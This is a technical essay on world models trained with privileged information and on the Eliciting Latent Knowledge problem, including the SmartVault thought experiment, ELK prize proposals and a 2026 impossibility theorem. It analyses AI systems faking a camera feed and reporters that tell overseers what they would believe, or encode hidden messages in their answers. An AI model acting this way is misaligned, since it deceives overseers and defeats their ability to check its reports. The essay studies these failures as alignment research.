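Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, tested a version of the Informed Dreamer on robot tasks with safety limits. It did slightly better than SafeDreamer, a Dreamer agent without the extra information, on one benchmark and worse on another. They attribute the worse result to information the agent could not recover from its observations. Hu and colleagues likewise expect such targets to help when the agent can infer the missing readings from the ones it has, for example, an object's pose from an image.

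### A second encoder that sees the answer

The Informed Dreamer's encoder must produce latents that predict i without seeing i. Lambrechts and colleagues noted in the first paper that this probably loosens the bound. In *Reinformed Dreamer*, Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026) derive the gap between the bound and the true log-probability. As in the plain ELBO, this gap is the KL to the exact posterior, which here is also conditioned on i and the reward. Part of it is the conditioning gap from leaving out later observations, and they call the rest the *information gap*.

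They also argue that the bound can be tight only if the observation contains everything in i, and that the Informed Dreamer therefore doesn't benefit from information the observation lacks. The museum example suggests that this is too strong. At the first step, the model that keeps the picture has a loss of 0.394 nats, which equals the joint entropy of the picture and the record. The bound is tight even though the picture often leaves the theft uncertain, because the decoder can express the remaining uncertainty as a probability.

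The argument is stronger when applied to weak decoders. If the ball is at −1 or +1 with equal probability and the decoder is Gaussian with variance 1, predicting the middle adds 0.5 nats to the loss. A latent that recorded the side would remove this loss, but only an encoder that sees the ball could supply that information. At full weight, recording the side adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of KL, which is more than the 0.5 nats it saves. At a weight of 0.1 it adds only 0.069 nats, so recording the side lowers the total loss.

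The Reinformed Dreamer therefore trains two encoders with one prior and one set of decoders. Writing q⁺ for the *privileged* encoder, which sees i, the objective is the sum of

```
privileged encoder:   E_q⁺[ log p(reward | h, z) + log p(i | h, z) ]  −  KL( q⁺(z | h, i) ‖ p(z | h) )

ordinary encoder:     E_q[ log p(reward | h, z) + log p(i | h, z) ]   −  KL( q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) )
```

Only the ordinary encoder's latents enter the memory, and imagination works as before. Both KL terms use weights of 0.5 for training the prior and 0.1 for restraining the encoder, with a floor of 1 nat.

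The hidden fact now affects the KL directly. In the museum example, the three-valued latent has a prior of 5% on "stolen, feed faked". On a night with a faked feed, the privileged encoder receives the record and assigns that state a probability of 1, so the KL is ln 20, or 2.996 nats. An ordinary encoder that followed Bayes' rule would have a KL of only 0.051 nats, because the picture looks normal. Averaged over all nights, the KL is 0.394 nats for the privileged encoder and 0.199 for the ordinary one. The difference, 0.196 before rounding, is the average information the record provides beyond the picture.

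This trains the prior to match the frequency of hidden thefts, because it must predict the privileged encoder's latents. Imagined nights can then include thefts that no camera shows. But the prior is also trained to predict the ordinary encoder's latents, with equal weight. If the ordinary encoder always encoded "safe" when the camera showed the diamond, the prior would settle on the average of the two and assign a faked feed a probability of 2.5%, half the true rate.

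In this arrangement, which Lambrechts and colleagues call *latent guidance*, the privileged encoder guides the prior, and the prior guides the ordinary encoder. The second link is weak on its own. With only the KL term, the ordinary encoder does best at any one step by copying the prior and ignoring the observation, and only the use of its latents in later predictions counteracts this. The reconstruction term for the ordinary encoder directly trains it to encode the observation. Lambrechts and colleagues describe that term as optional, but by this argument it contributes a good deal.

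Huang and colleagues connect their encoders directly in PIGDreamer, which computes one latent from the observation and the extra information together. A KL term pulls this latent and the ordinary one towards each other. The ordinary posterior is on the right of that KL, like the belief in *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder*, so the term favours the correct belief. When they removed the KL term, the agent did only marginally better than one with no extra information.

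The Reinformed Dreamer was tested on Varying Mountain Hike, Pop Gym and Velocity Control, with five runs per task. It matched or beat both Dreamer and the Informed Dreamer on all but four tasks, and Scaffolder, the method of Hu and colleagues, on all but about four. Scaffolder trains a second world model on the extra information and takes 80 to 120% longer to train than Dreamer, while the Reinformed Dreamer takes about 20% longer.

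These results are good, but the tests leave out both flickering suites, where the Informed Dreamer had its worst results. They also compare whole algorithms, so they can't separate the effect of the privileged encoder from that of the extra reconstruction term.

### Targets and labels

The Informed Dreamer keeps Dreamer's encoder inputs and KL term but changes the decoder's target. In the museum example, that change alone makes it useful for the model to keep a clue all night that it could otherwise drop. A latent keeps information that helps predict some target, provided the learning signal is strong enough for training to find that information.

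However, training the decoder to predict a fact can't add information that the observations lack. If no observation depends on whether the thief is left-handed, the decoder can learn how often thieves are left-handed in the training data, but not whether this one is.

The method also needs true labels for the hidden facts, though not for all of them. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes full access to the state as unrealistic in many settings, and finds that well-chosen partial signals can do as well as full access or better. In that work the signals go to the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training, so the result may not carry over to world models.

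But the available labels have to be right, because the decoder learns to predict the label rather than the fact. If a guard watching the same camera kept the museum's record, the guard would write "safe" on every night with a faked feed, and the model would learn to assign those thefts zero probability. Simulators and extra sensors avoid this problem for positions and speeds, but the hardest questions may have no trustworthy labels.

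## The predictor in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report

The Informed Dreamer needs true labels for hidden facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers how, when nobody has such labels, to train a model to report facts that it infers for its predictions but that people can't check. The museum and its diamond come from the report's thought experiment. An appendix describes a predictor with a prior, a posterior and a KL term, so the earlier calculations apply to it almost directly.

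### A vault run by prediction

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond, with a camera and many actuators. People can watch the video but can't operate all the actuators, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. The system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good judgment, and carries them out.

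Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. A sequence that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera can get the same judgment as one that stops the robber. In the SmartVault, the system's own actions may fake the feed, and the predictor receives those actions as input, whereas in the museum the thief faked the feed and the model received no advance information about it.

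Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor that gets the video right after such a sequence must in some sense "know" about the tampering. Otherwise it couldn't predict the camera's output once that output no longer shows the room. They want to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a training method that works however the predictor represents the world, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. The report's counterexamples therefore describe ways a method could fail, without estimating how often it would.

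### The loss as printed

In the appendix "Generative modeling details", the predictor is a variational autoencoder. Here `before` is the video so far, `action` is the sequence of actions, and `after` is the video that follows.

```
prediction   (the prior):               p(z | before, action)
posterior    (the encoder posterior):   q(z | before, action, after)
observation  (the decoder):             p(after | z)
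```

The decoder receives only z, so any information it uses from the earlier video and the actions must pass through z. The prior and the encoder both receive that information, so encoding it in z adds nothing to the KL.

The text describes the objective as the standard variational lower bound on the log-probability of `after`. The code computes something else:

```
printed code:     KL( prior ‖ posterior )  −  log p(after | z),     z drawn from the prior
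standard bound:   KL( posterior ‖ prior )  −  log p(after | z),     z drawn from the posterior
```

(The direction of the printed KL assumes the usual convention for such a function call. The code is explicit about where the sample comes from.)

Taken literally, the printed loss contains the posterior only in the KL term. The encoder can bring that term to zero by copying the prior, whatever `after` contains, so it learns nothing from the outcome. The loss then reduces to the standard bound for a model in posterior collapse, where the decoder has to predict the video from a latent drawn before the outcome.

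In the museum example, the latent for theft had a loss of 0.199 nats under the standard bound. Under the printed loss, the model would often draw "safe" on a night when the camera shows an empty case. The decoder gave that combination probability zero, so the loss is infinite. If the decoder gives it 1% instead, the loss is still 0.285 nats. A decoder that ignores the draw gets 0.199, the lowest possible. So z could summarise the earlier video and the actions, but a random guess about what happened would raise the loss whenever it changed the predicted video.

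The code needs two corrections, one to the direction of the KL and one to the sampling. If only the KL changes direction, the encoder still copies the prior. If only the sampling changes, the encoder learns from the outcome, but the penalty is infinite if it rules out anything the prior allowed. Even after an empty case was observed, it could not rule out that the diamond was still there.

Christiano and colleagues evidently intended the standard bound. They name it, and they describe the loss as penalising the difference between the model's prediction and its later estimate of what happened. The pseudocode also has at least one other slip, a later call that passes `after` to the prediction model instead of `action`. Their reporter, too, makes sense only with the standard bound. It answers questions using a latent drawn from the posterior, and people judge the answers in light of the outcome,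 so if the posterior ignored the outcome, the reporter's answers about it would be guesses. The rest of this discussion assumes the standard bound.

### Whether the KL term hides tampering

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" attributes the difficulty to the reporter, not the KL term. But there is a serious argument that the KL term would remove information about tampering from the latent, and an equally serious reply.

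Hoffman and Johnson showed that the average KL includes a penalty on the mutual information between latent and observation. Evidence of tampering arrives through observations, and a good fake leaves little of it. Suppose someone fakes the feed on 1% of runs, and the actions don't help predict which ones. The fake is 0.02 too bright in 100 pixels. With PlaNet's decoder, whose noise has variance 1, ignoring the difference adds 100 × 3 × 0.0004 / 2 = 0.06 nats to the reconstruction loss on those runs, or 0.0006 on average. Recording the tampering with certainty adds 0.056 nats of KL on average, over 90 times as much. The total loss is therefore lower if the encoder treats fake and genuine videos alike, even though the evidence was in the pixels. The search for actions makes this worse, because it favours whatever looks best to people, including the fakes with the faintest traces.

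The prior receives the actions, so if they cause the tampering, it can predict the tampering before any new video arrives. The posterior then matches the prior, and the KL term is zero. This is the central case in the SmartVault example. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the forum post that announced the report, one participant describes the model's knowledge in the same way, saying that the model caused the corruption and had to reason about it to predict what would follow.

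The faint trace is also a weaker example than it looks. The best encoder still follows Bayes' rule under its own decoder, so the KL term doesn't make it understate the evidence. If the decoder assumes noise of variance 1, the extra brightness is almost no evidence, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of tampering only from 1% to about 1.06%. If the decoder instead learned that the camera's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the same trace would provide 600 nats of evidence on each tampered run, and the encoder would record it.

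Tampering can also have later consequences. Suppose again that 1% of runs involve tampering that the actions don't reveal. A fake feed always flickers, and a genuine one flickers on 1% of runs. At the end of the video, a guard opens the vault and the camera shows whether the diamond is there.

| Model | KL | Reconstruction loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No latent, flicker and opening predicted separately | 0 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
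| Latent records the tampering | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.111 |
| No latent, decoder predicts the opening from the flicker | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The model has to account for the flicker and the missing diamond with or without a latent for tampering. The latent accounts for both at once, so recording it lowers the total by 0.042 nats, even with the KL term included. If the guard never opens the vault, the models with and without the latent have the same total, 0.098 nats.

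The last row, which describes the predictor in the appendix, complicates the reply. The observation model there is autoregressive, so it predicts each part of the video from the parts before it as well as from z. Once it has produced a flicker, it can raise the probability of a missing diamond without using z. Chen and colleagues found with images that when a decoder can model the data without the latent, the latent tends to carry little information. The inference about tampering would then take place in the decoder's activations, but this reporter reads only z.

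In the forum discussion, one commenter argues that a model has a higher expected loss after tampering, because something might disrupt the fake and reveal that the diamond is missing. A good model would therefore predict slightly different futures for a real diamond and a faked one. The commenter allows an exception, in which another AI guards the fake so well that it never fails. The respondent agrees that tampering that never produces a signal is unrealistic, but welcomes the exception as a clean counterexample. They were debating how to measure the distance between two models' states, but whether tampering ever has a visible consequence also matters for the KL term.

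| Situation | Effect of the objective on tampering in z |
|---|---|
| The actions reveal it, and the video depends on it | no KL for representing it, and a reward if the decoder needs it |
| The actions reveal it, but no video ever depends on it | none |
| A faint trace reveals it, and the decoder overstates the camera's noise | the encoder discards the trace |
| A clear trace and a later consequence, predicted separately | a reward for recording it |
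| A clear trace and a later consequence, with a decoder that can link them itself | none |

Only the third row resembles hiding, and the decoder's noise setting contributes to it as much as the KL does. A KL weight above 1 would have a similar effect. The second and last rows are less striking, but they are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to read z, because the objective doesn't determine whether z contains the fact.

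### Two reporters for the same latent

Even if z contains the truth about the diamond, the reporter still has to learn to output it. People train it by asking questions they think they can answer with confidence, and its loss rises when they judge an answer to be bad.

Christiano and colleagues hope that training produces a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's state into human concepts. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond among the points and reports which of these places it is in. It reports a theft even if the video looks normal.

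The alternative is a *human simulator*. It works out from z what the video shows, then works out what a person would conclude from watching it. The museum's three-valued latent is enough to tell the two apart:

| What z records | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "safe" | "safe" |
| Stolen, case in view | "stolen" | "stolen" |
| Stolen, feed faked | "stolen" | "safe" |

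If people label every night from the camera feed, the simulator matches all the labels and the translator doesn't, so training favours the simulator. If the researchers leave out every night with a faked feed, the two reporters have the same loss. The KL term can't directly favour either one, because it doesn't contain the reporter's parameters.

Whether training produces the simulator or the translator then depends on what kind of solution it tends to find. A preference for simple solutions may favour the simulator, which is the wrong one. The simulator needs a model of how people interpret video, while the translator needs a map from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which can become more complicated as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. For a small predictor, the translator may well be simpler.

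Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally. To find such an object in the predictor's state, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, which takes a description proportional to the pattern's size. The simulator needs only rules for how objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly with the size of the object. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler, and by a similar argument it can also be faster.

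With perfect labels, the direct translator would fit the training data as well as the human simulator, but no better. The report's appendix on data errors discusses collecting a billion answers without one mistake, and suggests using AI critics to point out where a human judgment might be wrong.

### Training on outcomes, answering about plans

The reporter trains on latents from the posterior, which is conditioned on the outcome. When the SmartVault evaluates a plan, the outcome hasn't happened yet, so the latents have to come from the prior. Some of the report's proposals for improving the reporter involve sampling a latent from the prior, decoding it into an imagined video and asking the reporter questions about that video.

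With an accurate model and an exact encoder, the change does little harm on familiar actions. The posterior averaged over all possible outcomes is the prior, so the reporter receives the same latents in the same proportions. But each latent describes only one possible course of events, so a planner needs many latents. In 1,000 draws from the museum's prior, about 950 pictures show the diamond. A direct translator would report a theft in about 100 of the draws, including about 50 in which a faked feed still shows the diamond. A human simulator would miss those 50 and report only the other 50 or so.

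If the encoder's codes don't match the prior on average, the prior produces latents unlike any the reporter was trained on, which may be part of why Kwon and colleagues' obstacle probe lost accuracy at the first imagined step. The reporter also learns from fairly simple actions, because people can label only the runs they understand, while the planner searches through complicated ones. The prior may be less accurate for complicated actions too, and during planning no outcome is available to correct it.

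Imagined latents also allow a test that doesn't need true labels. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft, which it does 1% of the time. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera 49% of the time, while people think the chance is 1%. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of the imagined runs.

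A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of those runs and a successful defence in 1%, with no correlation between the two. A human simulator explains each safe-looking diamond as a person would, and a person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely. It therefore reports each in about 25% of runs, but almost never both in the same run. If the two reports were independent, both would occur in about 6% of runs. Researchers could penalise reporters for this negative correlation.

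Christiano and colleagues don't consider this a solution, because a bad reporter could learn to fake the missing overlap. It would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong, but it could do that using a model only somewhat better than people's own, without running the full predictor.

### Proposals from the prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for training an honest reporter, received 197, and awarded $274,000 in prizes. *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals by the counterexamples to them, and several of these counterexamples concern what a reporter might do with the latent.

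Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state z. A human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake, so it should do badly. But a reporter could use z as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. It would then sometimes report a theft when the video looks normal, but these reports would be unrelated to the real thefts.

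The most common idea among the prizewinners was to make the reporter's answers useful to a second AI, for example by having it reconstruct the predictor's state from them. A reporter can get around this by using its answers as a code. It can choose whichever wording carries the most information, and do the same with its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Versions that limit the possible answers and check them for consistency make this harder, and the Alignment Research Center had to make a more pessimistic assumption about the world to defeat them.

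Another group proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer people's questions but no longer to tell what the video shows. The shortest code, however, might come from simulating a person and then storing only that person's conclusions. This would discard everything in the state that means nothing to people, including details that a direct translator needs. Of the proposals, this one is the closest to using a KL penalty as a filter, and the same objection applies to that idea. The Alignment Research Center adds that such compression may not be computationally feasible, but that the proposal does seem to make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

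The simulator is also not necessarily slower, because it may not have to predict the whole video to work out what people will believe. The predictor may compute that tampering will succeed before it computes what happens to the diamond. From then on, "people will see a diamond" is easier to compute than the diamond's location.

If Christiano and colleagues had to handle a powerful system today, they would train many reporters in different ways and distrust any plan if even one of them reported tampering. A reporter that reports tampering where a person would see nothing wrong is unlikely to be simulating that person. This works only if training hasn't rewarded the reporters for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with each other.

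### An impossibility theorem about honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem in causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how facts in the world, an agent's decisions and its rewards affect one another. They use "latent" for a fact that the person asking can't observe, not for a variable inside a network. Their main definitions are

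- A *truthful* answer gives the actual value of the fact in question.
- An *honest* answer gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable.
- A *robustly capable* agent behaves optimally for its objective under every change in the environment's probabilities.
- An *evaluation simulator* gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. The human simulator is one example.

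Eliciting latent knowledge means finding a training strategy that produces a robustly capable and honest agent. The strategy includes the objective, the choice of data and the learning algorithm. The objective can depend only on facts the developers observe.

This definition of honesty is narrow. After the museum's camera shows the diamond, the correct probability of theft is 5.3%, so the honest answer is "safe", even on a night when the feed is faked. The answer would still be "safe" if the model's probability of theft were 49%, so someone guarding a diamond would do better to ask for the probability. Friedl and colleagues chose plain assertions over stated probabilities partly because language models usually answer that way, and they note that other readings of a question need other definitions.

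The first theorem shows that if the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are the true ones, so rewarding true answers also rewards honesty. But if evaluators make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, a model might learn to judge whether computer code is correct from examples that an engineer has labelled perfectly. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" lead to the same answers on all of these examples. The answers differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce one that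 pursues the second goal.

In the abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the result for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, but the theorem also requires the strategy to be indifferent. A learning algorithm that receives only behavioural feedback can still tend towards simpler or faster solutions, so it need not be indifferent. The theorem proves that correct feedback can't by itself guarantee an honest agent, which generalises the tie between the two reporters. It doesn't give the probability that an algorithm with such a tendency finds the simulator.

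The setting makes the problem easier by assuming that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This removes the translation problem that Christiano and colleagues focus on, but the guarantee still fails. Other assumptions limit the results. The questions are only about the values of facts, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The first two theorems also assume that an answer affects the agent's reward only directly, without changing anything else in the world first.

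The theorem is about training an agent to answer honestly. Its framework treats an agent as a rule that assigns behaviour to situations, with no internal state to inspect, so the theorem can't show that the truth is unreadable from z. It does apply to a reporter or probe that learns only from an evaluator's labels, because one can treat the reporter or probe as the agent and z as its observation, and the same ambiguity arises. A test that edits z and checks the predicted consequences uses evidence other than those labels, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability methods to future work.

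### Trusting only the confident answers

Bengio's conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* aims for a weaker guarantee. An ordinary probabilistic model learns what a variable means from examples of its value, so a variable for a fact that nobody observes has no fixed meaning in the model. Bengio proposes using sentences as the latent variables. "The camera feed is faked" already has a meaning in English, and a model that has learned from many other sentences may generalise to it without labelled examples.

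For this to work, the training data must separate facts from things people happened to write. A step that Bengio calls *truthification* marks a sentence as true only if it is certainly true, as with a proved theorem. It rewrites every other sentence as a statement that someone wrote it. Users then ask questions in the form reserved for facts, to get the model's own assessment instead of a prediction of what a person would write.

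The model can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". Bengio argues that with enough data and computation its confident answers become trustworthy, although it may still say "unknown" about things it could have worked out. He says this does not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but he thinks it is enough for a safety check that blocks an action unless the model is confident that the risk of harm is below a set limit. For uncertain events, the question can be about the probability, for example whether the chance of a theft is between 4% and 6%. The museum's pictures alone did not determine that probability, so in Bengio's scheme it would have to come from other knowledge, such as written accounts of burglaries.

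Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like this, which predict without pursuing goals. Whether that undermines Bengio's guarantee depends on which sentences the training data mark as true. If all of those sentences have been proved, the worst outcome he considers is a model that confirms only what people could prove. That model is safe, but it would often answer "unknown" to the vault's operators. If the data also include conclusions such as "the diamond is in the case, because the camera shows it", a model can learn a rule that is right throughout training but fails when the camera feed is faked.

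An audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might be hardest, and he named the possibility that the latent sentences drift away from their ordinary meanings. He has arguments against this happening but can't rule it out, and he suggests testing for it. In the vault example, "the diamond is safe" might come to mean that the diamond looks safe, with no change in the wording of the answer.
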